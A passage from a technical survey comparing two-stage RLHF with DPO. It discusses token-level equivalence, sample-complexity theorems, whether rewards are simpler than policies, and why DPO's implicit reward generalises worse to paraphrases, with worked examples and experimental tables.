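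The reward has a single feature, which marks (0,1) and has weight 2, and no term for the first token. The policy needs that weight at the second token and another weight, 1.434, at the first. Without the first-token weight, the result depends on which features each model has. The table shows the regularised value with unlimited comparisons spread equally over all pairs. The reference policy has a value of 0.5.

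| Reward features | Policy features | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks (0,1) | Marks (0,1) | 0.717 | 0.687 |
| Marks (0,1) | Marks (0,1), marks a first token 0 | 0.954 | 0.954 |
| Marks (0,1), marks a first token 0 | Marks (0,1), marks a first token 0 | 0.954 | 0.954 |

In the first row the two lists of features are identical, but the two routes still return different policies. The policy can't change the probabilities of its first token, so its implicit reward can't put (0,1) more than log 2 = 0.693 above an answer that starts with 1, however large the weight, while the true gap is 2. Two-stage RLHF learns the reward exactly and then finds the best policy available, which gives (0,1) probability 0.44. DPO fits the choices as well as it can within the limit and gives (0,1) probability 0.38.

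In the third row the classes match again. Let u be the policy's weight on the first token and w its weight on the second. The implicit reward gaps are those of a linear reward with weights u − log[(1 + e^w)/2] and w. Each pair of reward weights corresponds to exactly one pair of policy weights, so the two routes minimise the same loss and return the same policy on any dataset that determines the gaps. Choosing token by token therefore doesn't break the equivalence by itself. The equivalence holds whenever the features of the earlier tokens can absorb the normalising constants of the later ones, which they always can if every prefix has its own parameters. For it to hold in a language model, the soft value of each possible next token would have to be a linear function of the hidden state.

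Even then, the relationship between ω and θ is nonlinear, so a squared penalty or size limit on ω no longer has the simple counterpart in θ that it had when whole answers shared features.

The second row is the one that matters for sample size, because both routes converge to the optimum but DPO has to estimate one more weight than the reward model, the first-token weight. The large-sample formula for the expected shortfall gives 1.96/n for RLHF and 2.29/n for DPO. The difference is modest because there is only one extra weight.

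A policy can also be simpler than the reward it optimizes. The policy with u = 0 and w = 2 leaves the first-token probabilities unchanged, and it is optimal for a reward with weights −1.434 and 2. The policy has one non-zero weight and the reward has two. The recursion does not guarantee that a reward is simpler than its optimal policy, so expecting this is an assumption about what people want.

### A sparse reward and a dense policy

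Although the two routes have equal sample complexity for whole-answer log-linear policies, Shi and colleagues build a two-token task in which a reward model can learn from far fewer comparisons than DPO. Each first token a has a list of d features, ψ(a), and the reward is

r(a,b) = β [ r_sparse · ψ(a) + the first entry of ψ(a,b) ].

Only k of the d entries of r_sparse are non-zero. The pair features ψ(a,b) equal ψ(b) with r_dense · ψ(a) added to the first entry, where the vector r_dense is not sparse. The reference policy draws the second token independently of the first.

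By the recursion, the soft value after the first token is β (r_sparse + r_dense) · ψ(a) plus a constant. The r_sparse term is the first token's reward, and r_dense comes from the expected reward of the second token. The optimal policy's first-token weights are therefore r_sparse + r_dense, while the reward model's are only r_sparse. Shi and colleagues fix the second-token weights at their true values in both models. Judges compare only answers that repeat one token, such as (a,a) with (c,c).

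Their Theorem 10 concerns the mean squared error in reward gaps over the recorded pairs. The reward model can bring this error down to order √(k log d / n) if the developer adds an ℓ₁ penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute weights and so pushes most of them to zero. The error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, and ignoring constants:

| Comparisons n | Upper bound for the reward model, √(k log d / n) | Lower bound for DPO, d/n |
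|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 14,500 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The theorem requires n to be at least of order d, and its bounds separate the routes only while n is below d²/(k log d), which is about 14,500 here. Above that threshold, the theorem doesn't show that DPO is worse. Shi and colleagues quote an older result that ordinary maximum likelihood achieves an error of order d/n for a linear reward.

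Theorem 11 converts the errors into shortfalls in regularised value. RLHF's shortfall is at most a multiple of the fourth root of k log d / n, and DPO's is at least a multiple of d/n, where the multiples depend on the covariance of the compared features. If these multiples are ignored, the bounds cross at about 2,400 comparisons, so they separate the methods only over a narrow range. The range is narrow partly because the proof for RLHF uses the same first-order Cauchy–Schwarz step as the RLHF proof of Nika and colleagues. A second-order argument would replace the fourth root with a square root and move the crossing to about 14,500 comparisons.

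The separation comes from the ℓ₁ penalty, because only the reward weights are sparse. With the second-token weights fixed, a policy with first-token weights θ has exactly the same implicit reward gaps as a reward model with weights θ − r_dense. The two classes match, so without a penalty both routes return the same policy.

A developer could get the same result from DPO by penalising θ's distance from r_dense instead of from zero. The lower bound is meant to hold for every DPO estimator, but its proof takes the worst case over all possible sums r_sparse + r_dense, as if the learner knew nothing about r_dense. In fact, the learner has the features and the reference policy, which determine r_dense in this task. In a real language model, nobody can compute the equivalent correction, because it is a soft value over all possible continuations. The reward model's advantage may therefore survive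 in practice if real rewards are sparse in the network's features.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of sample size on GPT-2-large, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF data. They ran separate tests for judgements of which answer was better and which was safer. They trained one copy of the fine-tuned model as a reward model with a linear head and another with DPO. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training data. On both kinds of judgement, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

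This agrees with the direction of Theorem 10 but doesn't test its mechanism, because the theorem relies on an ℓ₁ penalty and none is reported for the experiment. The two methods also shared training settings, which were reportedly not tuned extensively. As the section on optimisers showed, equal step sizes are not equivalent for the two methods when β differs from 1. In one configuration, the reward model on 9,000 safety comparisons, the number of training passes was doubled to raise training accuracy.

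### Are rewards simpler than policies?

Swamy and colleagues propose a broader version of the same idea, based on the common belief in computer science that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. If people's preferences follow a simple rule, a reward model may learn that rule from few examples, even when its network could represent much more complicated ones. The second stage of RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

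Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward model is confined to a simple class, then under two realisability assumptions RLHF returns the maximum-likelihood policy among those that are optimal for some reward in that class. In the second row of the two-token table, for example, RLHF is equivalent to DPO restricted to the curve u = log[(1 + e^w)/2]. But nobody knows how to impose such a restriction on a language model directly. They argue that a policy's logits are already soft values, so DPO has to learn soft values from the start, which is harder than learning a reward.

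Their evidence comes from the summarisation experiments described earlier, in which DPO on samples ranked by a reward model beat plain DPO. They add several controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward model much smaller than the policy | Picks the best of N summaries nearly as well as one of the policy's size |
| Reward model much larger than the policy | No discernible improvement |
| Two-word summaries (at most 5 tokens instead of 53) | Ranked samples improve the DPO policy by about 1 point at most |
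| Preferences defined by ROUGE-L | Ranked samples do not improve the DPO policy |

The small reward models suggest that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one. Shi and colleagues make the same point, citing an OpenAI system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

The last two controls tested cases where the second stage should have little advantage. With two words, the early tokens must encode the value of only a few later ones, so the policy should be about as simple as the reward. ROUGE-L counts how many words of a human-written summary reappear in order, so a reward model would have to store the human summaries, and a model that had stored them could write them out. In both cases the advantage of the second stage nearly or completely disappeared.

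Neither control isolates the effect of simplicity, though. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the two-word summaries, so the source of the data changed along with the length. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model isn't given the human summary it needs for the comparison, so it may simply have been inaccurate. An inaccurate reward removes RLHF's advantage whether or not the policy is simple. An extra pass of plain DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

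Another control by Swamy and colleagues fits less well with the hypothesis that the benefit comes from searching a smaller set of policies. They drew all the summaries from the fine-tuned reference model and had GPT-4o choose the winners. DPO on samples ranked by a reward model, starting from that same reference model, then did only about as well as plain DPO. They find this unsurprising, since the reward model only relabels the kind of samples that GPT-4o had already labelled. But if the hypothesis were right, one would expect some gain here too. A second round that started from the DPO policy did improve that policy.

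The hypothesis also implies that the gap vanishes with enough data. Swamy and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant over the dataset sizes they tried, and they take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy.

### Verifying without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one version of this explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is worse at judging answers because the policy must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

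A policy may almost never write a correct answer even if its implicit reward puts every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one. For some such policies, the probability of writing a correct answer is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. One example is the optimal policy for a reward of δ on correct answers and 0 on the rest. It multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β)/Z, and Z is at least 1. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is at most about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy does so about twice in 100 million.

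This may seem to conflict with the recursion, by which early tokens must encode the value of what follows. For the same reward, the soft value of a prefix s is

V(s) = β log[ 1 + p(s)(exp(δ/β) − 1) ],

where p(s) is the reference policy's chance of completing s correctly. The value stays close to zero until p(s) is of order exp(−δ/β), about 1 in 22,000 in this case. On a hard problem the early tokens therefore need almost no adjustment, and the implicit reward builds up over the last tokens, when a correct ending has become likely enough to matter.

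Razin and colleagues tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. They trained Pythia models with about a billion parameters on pairs in which only the preferred answer was a valid cycle. On new graphs, the explicit reward model (a linear head on the hidden state) ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly, and the implicit reward ranked 99.3% correctly. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid cycles, even for the training graphs.

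This result comes from one synthetic task and one model size, and accuracy near 100% leaves little room for a difference to show. It still shows that a hard generation problem need not make the implicit reward less accurate. The hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues is about how many examples each model needs, so it survives in a weaker form, although the implicit reward did not need more examples in this task.

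### Rewards that follow the words

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two models use tokens. They freeze the hidden states and calculate how one training step on a comparison changes the reward of a new answer. For the explicit reward model, the change depends on whether the new answer's hidden state resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so training should also raise the reward of a paraphrase of the winner.

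The change in the implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from the training answer. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. If the model gives each of two words probability ½ in some context, the coefficient is +0.5 when the new answer uses the same word as the winning answer and −0.5 when it uses the other. Raising the probability of one word lowers that of the other, so a preference for one phrasing can lower the reward of another phrasing with the same meaning.

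When answers are one token long and hidden states are frozen, the explicit reward's features are the hidden state after the prompt and the answer. The policy's features are the hidden state after the prompt alone, placed in the block that multiplies the chosen token's weights. Both losses are logistic regressions, but on these different features. If a token never appears in the comparisons, the policy's weights for it never change. By their Theorem 2, the implicit reward is therefore the same for any two unseen tokens, which counts as 50% accuracy. The explicit reward model eventually ranks correctly every such pair that the widest-margin separator of the training data ranks correctly.

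Swamy and colleagues argue that for one-token answers, learning the reward and learning the policy should be equally hard, because a single normalisation turns one into the other. This is true when both models can set every token's score freely, but Theorem 2 shows that it fails for a network whose reward head reads the token and whose policy head has separate weights for each token. So the gain of about 1 point with two-word summaries doesn't support the token account, although Theorem 2 concerns answers with unseen tokens, which the experiment didn't test for.

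To test paraphrases, Razin and colleagues used statements from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees. They wrote four answers that agree, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagree. They trained both kinds of reward on four language models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three random seeds and with all the weights free to change:

| Answers at test time | Prompts | Explicit reward accuracy | Implicit reward accuracy |
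|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

Accuracy near zero is far worse than guessing and means that the implicit reward almost always preferred the paraphrase that disagreed. Theorem 2 predicts only ties, so with longer answers the negative coefficients must reverse the preference. The test is also extreme, because the training data contain only eight distinct answers, and a varied dataset would contain many phrasings of the same opinion.

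Larger experiments found a smaller effect in the same direction. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each, on the UltraFeedback preference data. They tested the rewards on new UltraFeedback answers, on the same answers after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. The explicit reward was more often the more accurate of the two on both the reworded answers and the ordinary new ones, though its accuracy also fell when answers were reworded.

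On mathematics and code, however, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. A second set of runs, trained on mathematics, gave a similar pattern. The explicit reward was more robust on another mathematics benchmark, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of wording, but it had no clear advantage on chat and code. Both were close to perfect on held-out problems from the training benchmark. If the reward were always easier to learn than the policy, we would not expect the explicit reward to tie or lose on unfamiliar subjects.

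These tests measure how well each reward ranks pairs of answers, but they don't compare the policies that RLHF and DPO would return. As in the earlier example of lopsided comparisons, a reward that predicts choices better can lead to a worse policy. However, Razin and colleagues report that explicit rewards separate good and bad answers by a wider margin relative to the rewards' spread, and they cite their earlier work, in which a wider margin made reinforcement learning easier.
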